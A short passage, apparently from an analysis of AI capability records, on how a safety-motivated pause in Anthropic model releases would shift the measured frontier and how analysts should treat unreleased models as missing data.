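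How much a pause affects the record depends on how close the competition is. Removing every Anthropic model from the September data lowers the August 2026 record by only 0.8 points, because GPT-5.5 Pro was just behind Fable 5. Fable 5.2 is now among the top two, so a pause could hold the record back by more, particularly if other companies follow. An analyst fitting a trend through this period should mark the pause on the chart and treat Anthropic's unreleased models as missing data. Counting them as failed attempts at the record would make a decision about safety look like a slowdown in capability.
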